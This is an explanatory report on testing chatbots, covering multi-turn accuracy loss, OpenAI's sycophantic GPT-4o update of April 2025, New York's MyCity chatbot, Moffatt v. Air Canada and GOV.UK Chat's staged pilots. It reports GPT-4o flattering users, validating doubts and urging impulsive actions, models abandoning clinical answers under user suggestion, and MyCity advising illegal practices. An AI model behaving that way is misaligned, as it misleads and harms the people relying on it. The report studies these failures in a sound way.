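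The tasks also included writing Python functions, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, captioning tables and summarising documents. The researchers tested 15 models, ran each task ten times in each format and simulated more than 200,000 conversations, at a cost of about $5,000. On average, models scored 39% lower when the information came in pieces. When the researchers put the same pieces into one message as a bulleted list, models kept 95% of their original score, so the new wording did not cause the drop.

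The models' score in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Setting the temperature to zero for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to offer a complete solution too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then to build on that solution when given new facts. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and their long replies introduced further assumptions.

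Repeating the user's facts helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when one message contained everything and 59.1% when the same information was spread over several messages. Adding a final message that restated all the facts raised the lower score to 76.6%, but in real use there is no way to know which message will be the last. Restating the facts so far in every message raised the score only to 65.3%.

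The simulated users were unusually cooperative. They always supplied everything the model needed and never strayed off topic, so the researchers think the real decline is probably larger. The scoring was also generous, because each conversation earned the score of its best answer (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, conference version). A person who acted on the first answer would often do worse.

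Few people reveal exactly one fact per message, but in a smaller experiment with 31 tasks, the researchers varied the number of pieces from one to eight and found that the decline began at two and hardly depended on the number after that. The study therefore explains why tests of single questions overestimate accuracy, but not why Bing became worse at the fifteenth question than at the fifth. The decline also does not occur in every conversation. Two models translated a document about as well a few sentences at a time as all at once, because each message was a separate small task. A town library's chatbot would probably cope with a series of unrelated questions about renewals, but would be more likely to go wrong if a reader explained over six messages why a fine was unfair.

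### Newer models

When Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss in accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Real users often think aloud, suggesting a change and then dropping it. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added this behaviour to 414 of Laban's tasks and scored only the final answer. In one example, a customer buying four bags considers buying two instead, then decides to stay with four. The table gives the share of correct answers. The two columns for individual models combine their scores on the four types of task.

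| How the user gave the task | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| In pieces | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| In pieces, with two clarifying questions added | 51% | 61% | 54% |
| In pieces, with a change suggested and accepted | 50% | 60% | 62% |
| In pieces, with a change suggested and rejected | 47% | 54% | 58% |

Merely mentioning two bags made models more likely to get the price of four wrong. On average, a suggestion that the user rejected lowered accuracy slightly more than one the user accepted.

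The overall decline may be overstated. When database questions were given in pieces, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43%, including Claude Sonnet 5 and some much weaker models. Such different models are unlikely to score so similarly by coincidence. Some questions may have become ambiguous when the researchers split them, so the test may account for part of the decline. On Python tasks, the best recent models seem to have nearly solved the problem, with GPT-5.6 Luna going from 96% to 93%.

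Researchers disagree about why models do worse when a task is spread over several messages. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models misunderstand what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do the task. Training results support the view that the models have the ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to a task given in pieces as they would if it came in a single message, and the models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

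*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing a model's earlier replies improves its final answer. The researchers replaced all the earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the final message again. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, the average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100. But the effect was large in some conversations. The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations chosen because the model had done clearly worse when given the task in pieces. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements must have been luck, since there were about six replacements per conversation, but a check on one model found that the edits helped more than running the conversation again. Most earlier replies therefore seem to make no difference,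 but a few bad ones matter a great deal.

Retrieving passages before answering does not prevent a chatbot from losing accuracy when a question comes in pieces. Every retrieval method tested in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) did worse on such questions, and the method that scored best on complete questions lost the most accuracy. This happens partly because a fragment of a question leads the search to different passages. An operator who has tested a retrieval chatbot only on complete, well-phrased questions has probably overestimated its accuracy.

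Newer models still repeat themselves. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, simulated conversations with 14 models, including GPT-5.4. Each conversation began with a request that looked harmful but was not, such as how to run an Instagram page that imitates a celebrity. For each request, they listed about 18 pieces of information the user needed and checked which ones each reply supplied. A piece that an earlier reply had supplied counted as repetition. When users explained their purpose, GPT-5 mini gave them more of this information than the other closed models did, but it also repeated itself more. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, repeated itself least.

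People repeat themselves too, so a chatbot's rate of repetition needs a human rate for comparison. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* found that, in the emotional-support conversations discussed in the previous section, GPT-4 and two other models reused a tactic from one reply in the next 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters. The human supporters' conversations came from a different collection, which may account for some of the gap. A standard software measure of similarity in meaning showed no difference between the models and the people, so a team relying on it would have missed the repetition.

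### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025, and everyone had it by Friday. Even in short conversations, the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with people and flattered them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

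OpenAI first published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison found this account "relatively thin". He was much happier with OpenAI's longer post of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

The longer post describes four kinds of check before a release:

- Offline evaluations, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, along with tests of its personality and general usefulness.
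- Spot checks by experienced staff, who talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should. OpenAI called these "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch. They dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- A small A/B test, which compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage.

The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model.

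OpenAI also wrote in the post that it used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch. So in spring 2025, a chatbot with 500 million weekly users had safety checks that could stop a release, but apparently no firm pass mark for false statements.

### How approval rewards agreement

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This change and others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

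An invented example shows how that can happen. A reader writes to the library's chatbot, "So I can renew as often as I like, can't I?" The accurate reply is that the limit is two renewals, and the agreeable reply is yes. Suppose the main signal gives the accurate reply 0.9 and the agreeable one 0.6, and that 40% of readers would give the accurate reply a thumbs up, compared with 80% for the agreeable one. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the scores are

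accurate: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.4w

agreeable: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w

| Weight on approval | Accurate reply | Agreeable reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training teaches the model to tell readers what they want to hear once the weight exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 keeps it below that threshold. Raising it again to 0.5 might look just as harmless, but it crosses the threshold. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

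User ratings can reward bad advice even if people don't prefer falsehoods, because people rate a reply when they read it, before they learn whether the advice was good. For example, a user may be pleased to hear "yes" and be fined three weeks later for acting on it, when nobody is asking for a rating anymore. The students in Finch and colleagues' study likewise rated conversations with little regard to factual errors.

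The A/B test could not correct this because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs up, and then counted thumbs up to decide whether the new model was better. A larger test would have made the company more certain that users liked the update, but no better able to tell whether the model agreed with people who were wrong. Bing's 71% had a similar weakness, since users rated individual answers, and those ratings showed little about how the chatbot would respond to the fifteenth question in a session.

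An A/B test is still useful if the team measures something that flattery cannot improve. Raters with access to the facts could read a random sample of replies from both versions, without knowing which was which, and mark every reply that accepted a false claim. Before any user sees the model, the team could also run a simpler test by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong opinion attached, and counting how often the answer changes.

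In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models clinical questions with the possible answers spread over several messages. Some models that had at first declined to answer later switched to whatever answer was suggested. They did so up to 50% of the time, at almost the same rate whether the suggestion was right or wrong. A satisfaction score would hardly distinguish such a model from one that changes its answer for good reasons.

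### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is indirect or comes only from testers' impressions, and even if the A/B test looks good. In April it had made the opposite choice. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to spot checks, and have volunteers try the model in an "alpha" phase before some releases. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, but said it would in future announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training.

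The company makes substantial commitments in these posts, but it does not specify how often a model may flatter a user before the launch stops, or who can overrule the testers. Because its rule is only that behaviour may block a release, the company can still decide each time to go ahead.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether later releases follow the new rules. They can check whether an update comes with a list of limitations and whether volunteers could try it first. But a launch that OpenAI cancelled might leave no public trace, and one that went ahead does not show whether testers' objections could have stopped it. The two posts, written within days of the withdrawal, show only what OpenAI intended to do. Better evidence would be a sycophancy score for each new model, published next to a limit set before the test. An example of a release that OpenAI held back despite good A/B results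 would be stronger still.

### Release as a source of evidence

Microsoft defended its early release by arguing that a product like Bing "can't be done solely in the lab". The argument has considerable merit, because test designers can't include uses they haven't thought of. Microsoft had not fully expected people to use a search engine for social entertainment, and testers paid to look things up might never have chatted for two hours. OpenAI similarly learned how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in that setting than in a request for computer code.

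Microsoft and OpenAI both had reasons to look for these faults before release. By 2023 the Stanford team had published its finding that Chirpy Cardinal's language model often derailed after a few turns, and Microsoft had seen in 2016, with its own chatbot Tay, what can happen when users set out to provoke a system. Paying a few dozen people to talk to Bing for an hour, some of them rudely, would probably have revealed both problems. At OpenAI, staff had discussed sycophancy and testers had felt that something was wrong before the public release revealed how serious the fault was.

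A company that waits for complaints will also mostly learn about its most conspicuous mistakes. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend because it appeared in reply after reply. If the update had instead made one more answer in a hundred false, few users would have known. Chirpy's users seldom objected even to obvious errors.

The harm to users depends on how many receive the system and whether they know it is a trial. Bing's early users had joined a limited preview, though Roose still had a sleepless night. ChatGPT's users had not volunteered for a trial, and most could not have known that the model had changed. Nobody has published a count of those who acted on its advice that weekend. If one in 10,000 of the 500 million weekly users did, that would be 50,000 people. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it could not reverse any resignations or quarrels that the advice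 had already led to.

OpenAI and Microsoft could have learned most of the same lessons from smaller releases. OpenAI did run an A/B test with a limited group of users, but it mainly asked them whether they liked the model. If it had read a sample of their conversations for bad advice, it might have found the problem before the other users received the update. Microsoft could have started with the five-exchange limit that it later introduced in a hurry, let a few hundred volunteers have longer conversations, and raised the limit for everyone else once the chatbot proved reliable in the longest of them.

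## New York City's MyCity chatbot: wrong answers and who is responsible

OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within four days, but New York City kept its chatbot for business owners online for 22 months after reporters found that it was advising people to break the law.

The city launched the chatbot on 16 October 2023 as part of MyCity, its project to bring city services together on one website. Business owners could type a question about permits, regulations or avoiding fines, and the chatbot would compose an answer from more than 2,000 city web pages. It ran on a service from Microsoft and its partner OpenAI, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the launch. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, promised "No more Googling". Mayor Eric Adams said at the launch that limiting the chatbot to the city's own pages would ensure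 "accurate and correct information". That limit doesn't ensure accuracy, because a model can still misstate a page it has retrieved.

Matt Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told the audience that the city had "used the business community to make sure that it was right". In the press release, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2023), one business owner mentions usability testing. The city gave no accuracy figure in either place. Usability testing shows whether people can find their way around a tool, but restaurant owners who don't know the law on tips can't tell whether an answer about tips is right. The city also announced in the press release that it would develop a framework for evaluating AI tools and their risks, which means it released its first citywide AI chatbot before it had the framework.

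### Tips, cash and housing vouchers

On 29 March 2024 the technology newsroom The Markup published *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* jointly with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented. Reporters had asked the chatbot questions that an employer, shopkeeper or landlord might have and compared its answers with the law. After The Markup contacted Rosalind Black, a housing director at the charity Legal Services NYC, she tried the chatbot and found the errors about lockouts and rent.

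| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | Employers may take a cut | They may not, though they can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
| Cash | Businesses may refuse it | City law has required them to accept it since 2020 |
| Housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept tenants who use them | Landlords may not refuse tenants because of where their income comes from, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
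| Work schedules | No rules on telling staff about changes | Such rules exist |
| Funeral prices | Funeral homes may conceal them | Federal rules forbid this |
| Lockouts | A landlord may lock out a tenant | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Rent | No limit on what a landlord may charge | Limits apply to the city's many rent-stabilised homes |

The rule on vouchers dates from 2008, and Quartz pointed out that it was on the city's own website. Nobody has published an explanation of why the chatbot got it wrong. Its search may not have covered that page, or the model may not have used the page after the search retrieved it.

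The chatbot's answers also varied. At one point it correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot had a fixed probability q of answering correctly, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would be (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls below 5% once q exceeds about 26%. So at the time of that test, the chatbot was probably right on this question less than about a quarter of the time. A tester who asked only once could still have received a correct answer and marked the question as passed.

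A few days later a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, and the chatbot replied with a firm no. Reporters asked the identical question twice more and got two very different replies, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*. In one, the chatbot described itself as an AI language model and not a lawyer, which they had not seen it do before. They suspected that somebody was changing the system, so these replies are weaker evidence of randomness than the replies to the ten identical questions.

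The Associated Press found more errors on 3 April. The chatbot wrongly suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, as Offenhartz (2024) reports in *New York City's AI chatbot*. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it told its customers. That same day, the chatbot was still telling users that bosses could take a cut of tips, five days after The Markup had reported that error, according to StateScoop's *After giving wrong answers, NYC chatbot to stay online for testing*.

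### Serious errors without an error rate

This evidence proves that the chatbot made serious errors on common questions. Businesses and landlords routinely pay staff, take payment and choose tenants. The law determines the correct answers to questions about these tasks, so reasonable people would not disagree about whether the chatbot was wrong, as they might when judging small talk. One error of this kind, repeated ten times out of ten, is a good reason to take a system offline or at least block the topic.

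The reporting can't show how often the chatbot was wrong, because the reporters chose questions where a mistake would matter and wrote about the mistakes. The chatbot may have consistently given good answers to simpler questions, such as which form to fill in.

The city's own figure does not show how often the chatbot was wrong. A spokesperson told The Markup that the chatbot had "already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers". That would be true if it had given 5,000 accurate answers and 100 wrong ones, an error rate of about 2%, or 5,000 of each, an error rate of 50%. The spokesperson did not say who had checked the answers.

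The city could have estimated the chatbot's error rate fairly easily. According to its web page, it reviewed users' questions to improve the answers and deleted other data within 30 days. Lawyers could have drawn 300 recent questions at random and checked each answer against the law. If 30 had been wrong, the estimated error rate would have been 10%, plus or minus about 3.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to decide whether to keep a legal information service open.

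### The pilot defence

Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot on 2 April 2024, arguing that real use reveals problems that tests miss. "You can't stay in the lab forever," he said, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2024). Ingrid Lewis-Martin, his chief adviser, compared the chatbot to the early MapQuest, which used to send drivers the wrong way. She and Maria Torres-Springer, a deputy mayor, both stressed that the chatbot was a pilot.

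Microsoft had made much the same argument about Bing, and it has some force. It is weaker for MyCity, because an employment lawyer could have written the questions about tips and schedules in an afternoon, while Microsoft could say that few people would have predicted two-hour conversations with a search engine.

A pilot also needs a limited group of users who know they are taking part, people who check the answers rather than wait for complaints, and a date for deciding whether to continue, based on a level of performance set beforehand. The British government came closer to this when it tested GOV.UK Chat in stages from 2023 to 2026. New York's chatbot had a "beta" label, a feedback form and a promise to review questions, but it was open to anyone on an official website, and the mayor had urged people to use it. Adams accepted that a trial might reveal enough to justify taking a system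 down "altogether", but he did not specify how many wrong answers that would take, so no result could oblige the city to stop.

Lewis-Martin complained that the reporters should have brought the errors to the city instead of writing a story. But in a real pilot the city would have looked for the errors itself, and the chatbot had been running for five months.

City officials also expected the chatbot to make fewer errors as people used it. Adams had predicted at the launch that it would become "smarter and smarter and smarter", and Torres-Springer now asked New Yorkers for feedback "so it can learn and we can learn". But a language model does not normally improve just because people ask it questions. Somebody has to notice a wrong answer and change the instructions, the documents or the model. A feedback form works only if users recognise errors, and a shopkeeper who has just read that refusing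 cash is legal has no reason to report it. Even Chirpy Cardinal's users rarely objected to its mistakes, most of which were much easier to see.

Fabien Levy, the deputy mayor for communications, objected that many of the reporters' questions had nothing to do with small business. This objection was weak, since landlords are often small businesses and the city had advertised help with complying with regulations. Adams conceded that the question about schedules was fair. In any case, a chatbot should decline to answer questions outside its subject.

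### The disclaimer

When The Markup tested the chatbot, the page carried a small warning that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The page also described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". After the investigation, the city made the warning more prominent and told users to double-check answers and not treat them as legal advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

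A warning like this doesn't help much when people are asking because they don't know the rule. They can't tell which answers are wrong, so they have to check all of them by searching the website, which the chatbot was supposed to save them from doing. The page suggested using the links in the replies, but the chatbot often gave none.

A warning could do more if every answer quoted the relevant passage and linked to it, because users could check the answer in seconds. Some people still wouldn't check, and the passage might leave out an exception. Los Angeles avoided the problem by not generating replies. Its chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city's chatbots used carefully selected content and no large language model. New York could have had lawyers write fixed replies on wages, tips and tenants, and let the model answer less risky questions.

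The city eventually improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Users also had to accept its limitations before they could start. At a press conference on 28 January 2026 (date from VICE), the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February it was offline. Mamdani was looking for ways to close a $12 billion budget gap and cited no new test, so his remark doesn't show how accurate the chatbot was by then. The decision to end the pilot, which had lasted more than two years, was as much about money as accuracy.

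Building the chatbot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000. Having lawyers spend half an hour on each of 200 test questions, at $300 an hour, would have cost $30,000, or about 5% of that amount.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

It is hard to know whether anyone acted on MyCity's wrong answers. Someone did act on a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, and the dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

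Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights, then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule.

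In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt had to prove to the Civil Resolution Tribunal that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given false or misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and suffered a loss as a result. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found for Moffatt on every point. Air Canada had denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

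Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never supplied them. Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars.

The decision doesn't show that a language model wrote the reply, though commentators often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee later promised that the airline would update the chatbot's "misleading words", which sounds more like editing a script. The reasoning would also apply to a generated reply, since Rivers held that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page.

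The decision is only a limited guide to cases like New York's. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. The duty of care rested on the relationship between a company and its customer, so the decision leaves open what a city owes people who ask it about the law. Rivers also doesn't mention any warning on Air Canada's chatbot, so a company with a prominent disclaimer could argue that its case is different. I doubt that argument would persuade a tribunal that thought customers shouldn't have to double-check. Kim mentioned the airline's case and said "That can't happen to government" on a panel in March 2024, weeks before the MyCity errors became public.

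Proving a loss can also be difficult. Moffatt had a screenshot and two receipts, but a tenant whom a landlord turned away on the chatbot's advice would never have seen the conversation.

Mamdani's administration has since proposed a rule requiring companies that use automated customer service to disclose it, offer a person instead and avoid giving irrelevant or incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). In August 2026 the state comptroller reported that the city itself had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on government use of AI (McDonough, 2026, in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*).

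### What official testing guidance asks for

New York had little official guidance to follow in 2023. There is more now, including the voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which IMDA, a Singapore government agency, published in January 2026. For a chatbot that answers questions, IMDA recommends that subject experts help write test questions with correct answers, covering both the questions people are likely to ask and those where a mistake would do most harm. It suggests at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with repeated runs because answers vary. It also recommends asking questions outside the chatbot's subject to see whether it declines, and checking whether its search finds the right documents. If a language model marks the answers, human experts should review a sample.

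IMDA does not set a universal pass mark for accuracy, because a medical chatbot needs a higher standard than one for general enquiries. It leaves each organisation to set its own mark before testing. The organisation may change the mark afterwards if it can justify the change, for instance because a person will now check the answers. Where no obvious figure exists, IMDA suggests requiring the chatbot to do at least as well as the people who did the job before, or as its previous version.

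There are two partial exceptions. IMDA wants no failures on tests for illegal content or high-stakes subjects such as self-harm. It also describes Litmus, a service that tests Singapore's government chatbots with prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies. Agencies can adjust the default pass mark of 95% safe responses, but even a single reply that could seriously mislead citizens calls for investigation. The pass mark measures safety under provocation, so a chatbot could reach it while getting the law on tips wrong every time.

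The recommended numbers of questions are enough to catch a bad system but not to show that errors are rare. By the rule of three, a chatbot that answers 200 questions without a mistake could still be wrong 1.5% of the time. IMDA acknowledges that rare failures need far larger tests, but it underestimates how large. In a footnote, it estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. That many prompts have only a 63% chance of producing even one such failure, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. Thirty questions written by an employment lawyer and a housing lawyer would very probably have exposed the New York chatbot's errors before launch, so the city didn't need a test that large.

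## GOV.UK Chat: testing in stages from 2023 to 2026

New York opened its MyCity chatbot to every business owner in the city on the day it announced the tool. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), the team behind the government website GOV.UK, first spent more than two and a half years testing its own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. Both chatbots compose their replies from official web pages. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services.

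| Stage | Who used it | Main evidence | What GDS did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, phases 1 to 3 | Government staff | Experts' grades, attempts to break the system | Showed it to outsiders |
| 2023, phase 4 | About a dozen users | User testing | Invited 1,000 people |
| Late 2023, phase 5 | Some of the 1,000 | 157 survey responses, experts' grades for a sample of answers | Judged the accuracy too low and reworked the system |
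| From November 2024, web pilot | 10,136 people, 23,838 questions | 1,084 graded answers, 576 survey responses | Added clarifying questions and moved to the app |
| October 2025, app pilot | 641 people, 2,670 questions | 1,338 reviewed questions, 45 survey responses | Decided to open it to all app users |
| From 26 March 2026, soft launch | More than 7,800 people, 15,000 questions | Monitoring of live use | Launched it publicly on 14 May |

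### Staff, a dozen users, then 1,000 invitations

Each phase in 2023 lasted a couple of weeks, and the team studied the results before starting the next, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Only staff used the chatbot in the first three phases. Experts graded the answers and the pages the search found, and the team used the grades to choose the chatbot's components. Colleagues from across government also tried to make the chatbot misbehave (red teaming). They found some weaknesses, and the team added safeguards.

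After a dozen users had tried the chatbot with good results, GDS invited 1,000 people to a private pilot. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Of the 157 people who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the replies useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts who graded a sample of answers rated them less favourably than the users had, and GDS concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. The chatbot also hallucinated a few times, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. It could not answer some questions because the relevant page was too long for the model.

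Users liked the chatbot but experts doubted it, and GDS sided with the experts and kept it off the site. OpenAI faced much the same choice with a GPT-4o update in 2025 and released it. GDS did not publish the accuracy it measured in 2023 or the level it required, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the chatbot fell.

### Ten thousand business users

The next pilot, for people who use GOV.UK to run a business, began in November 2024. Links to the chatbot appeared on selected business pages, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) let people in from a waiting list. By then the chatbot used GPT-4o. Specialists at HMRC, the tax authority, had scored answers while the team improved the system, and the team had compared the chatbot's answers with examples by GOV.UK's writers, according to GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024).

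The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of this pilot and the next. Reviewers scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, about one question in 22. Another 99 people each carried out five timed tasks, 15 kept a diary for a week, and 576 answered a survey. Researchers also traced 4,764 users' paths and analysed 29 conversations in detail.

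The chatbot sometimes failed to answer a question because of the way the person had phrased it, even though it should have been able to answer. GDS therefore let the chatbot ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous.

### Four weeks in the app

In October 2025 the Government Digital Service (GDS) tested the new version inside the GOV.UK phone app for four weeks, with a limit of 2,000 people, after which it would withdraw access. The chatbot had switched to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GDS's official transparency record, *DSIT* (the abbreviation for its parent department), gives these details. The test drew 641 people, and reviewers checked the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, meaning those covered by published guidance.

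This test was much closer to a real pilot than New York's open-ended "beta", but GDS did not publish a required accuracy for the chatbot before this or any other test.

On 16 December 2025, the Government Digital Service (GDS) announced in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) that it would open the chatbot to all app users early in 2026 and later bring it to the website. The figures from the pilots came out three months later, so the public learned of the decision before seeing the evidence, though GDS presumably had the figures when it decided.

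### What counts as accurate

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria the team used to judge every change to the system. Four were groundedness, factual accuracy, completeness and consistent performance. The fifth, relevance and answer rate, covered whether the chatbot addressed the question and correctly handled questions outside its scope. The sixth, reputational safety, meant avoiding inappropriate or inaccurate content that could embarrass the government.

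A change had to improve at least one of these without making any of the others worse. The rule helps choose between versions, but it doesn't set a level for release.

The evidence came from three sources. As the team changed the software, it repeatedly ran automated tests, including LLM judges, to compare answers with ideal ones. Subject experts and GOV.UK's writers graded real conversations. Security specialists, including the government's AI Security Institute, attacked the system. Since release, software has also monitored live conversations and flagged possible problems for people to review.

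GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of content published on GOV.UK, which is a stricter test than whether the answer is true. GDS says answers that fall short often address some parts of a question and miss others. In the library example, "Yes, twice" would fail because it omits the exception for reserved books. This strictness makes the accuracy figure more meaningful, but it also means that harmless gaps and falsehoods both count as failures, and GDS has not published the share of each.

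GDS also has not published how often people who asked the same question got the same answer, although it reported in its summary of the pilots that the system coped comfortably with demand. Inconsistent answers were one of MyCity's worst faults.

### From 76% to 90%

GDS reported in March 2026 that accuracy had risen from 76%, its earliest benchmark, to 90% across all topics. It credited its data scientists and better language models, without dividing the gain between them. Almost every part of the system had changed:

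- Passages. The first version processed whole pages. The software now cuts each page into sections along its headings. In October 2025 it had about 700,000 passages from roughly 100,000 pages.
- Search. After finding passages that are close in meaning to the question, the software reorders them so that more current and relevant types of document come first.
- Routing. A language model first decides what the message is, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question for GOV.UK, and chooses how to respond.
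- Instructions. The model now reasons before it answers, cites the pages it uses, and gives a partial answer when it cannot find a complete one.
- Guardrails. One filter blocks unsuitable questions, and another checks the finished answer before the user sees it.

The 76% and 90% figures may not be comparable. GDS did not give the date or sample for the earlier figure, and the web pilot covered only business questions, while the app pilot took questions on any subject. If the two sets of questions differed in difficulty, part of the rise would not come from changes to the chatbot.

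GDS also didn't specify which answers the 90% comes from. The most likely source is the 1,338 questions from the app pilot. The formula used for Alexa+ then gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 91.6%. The 1,084 pairs from the web pilot would give almost the same interval, 88.2% to 91.8%. Several questions came from the same person, which widens the range a little.

The larger uncertainty is who marked the answers. GDS uses both experts and automated tools, and has not published how often they agree or whether it corrected the automated scores. In the library example, an uncorrected LLM judge passed 96% of replies when probably about 91% should have passed. If a similar judge contributed to the 90% figure, it could be several points too high, and a larger sample would not fix that.

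### One substandard answer in ten

If errors are independent, a person who gets four answers has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of receiving at least one below the standard. The app testers asked about four questions each. People in the soft launch asked about two, which gives a 19% chance. Errors tend to cluster, so the real figures are probably lower.

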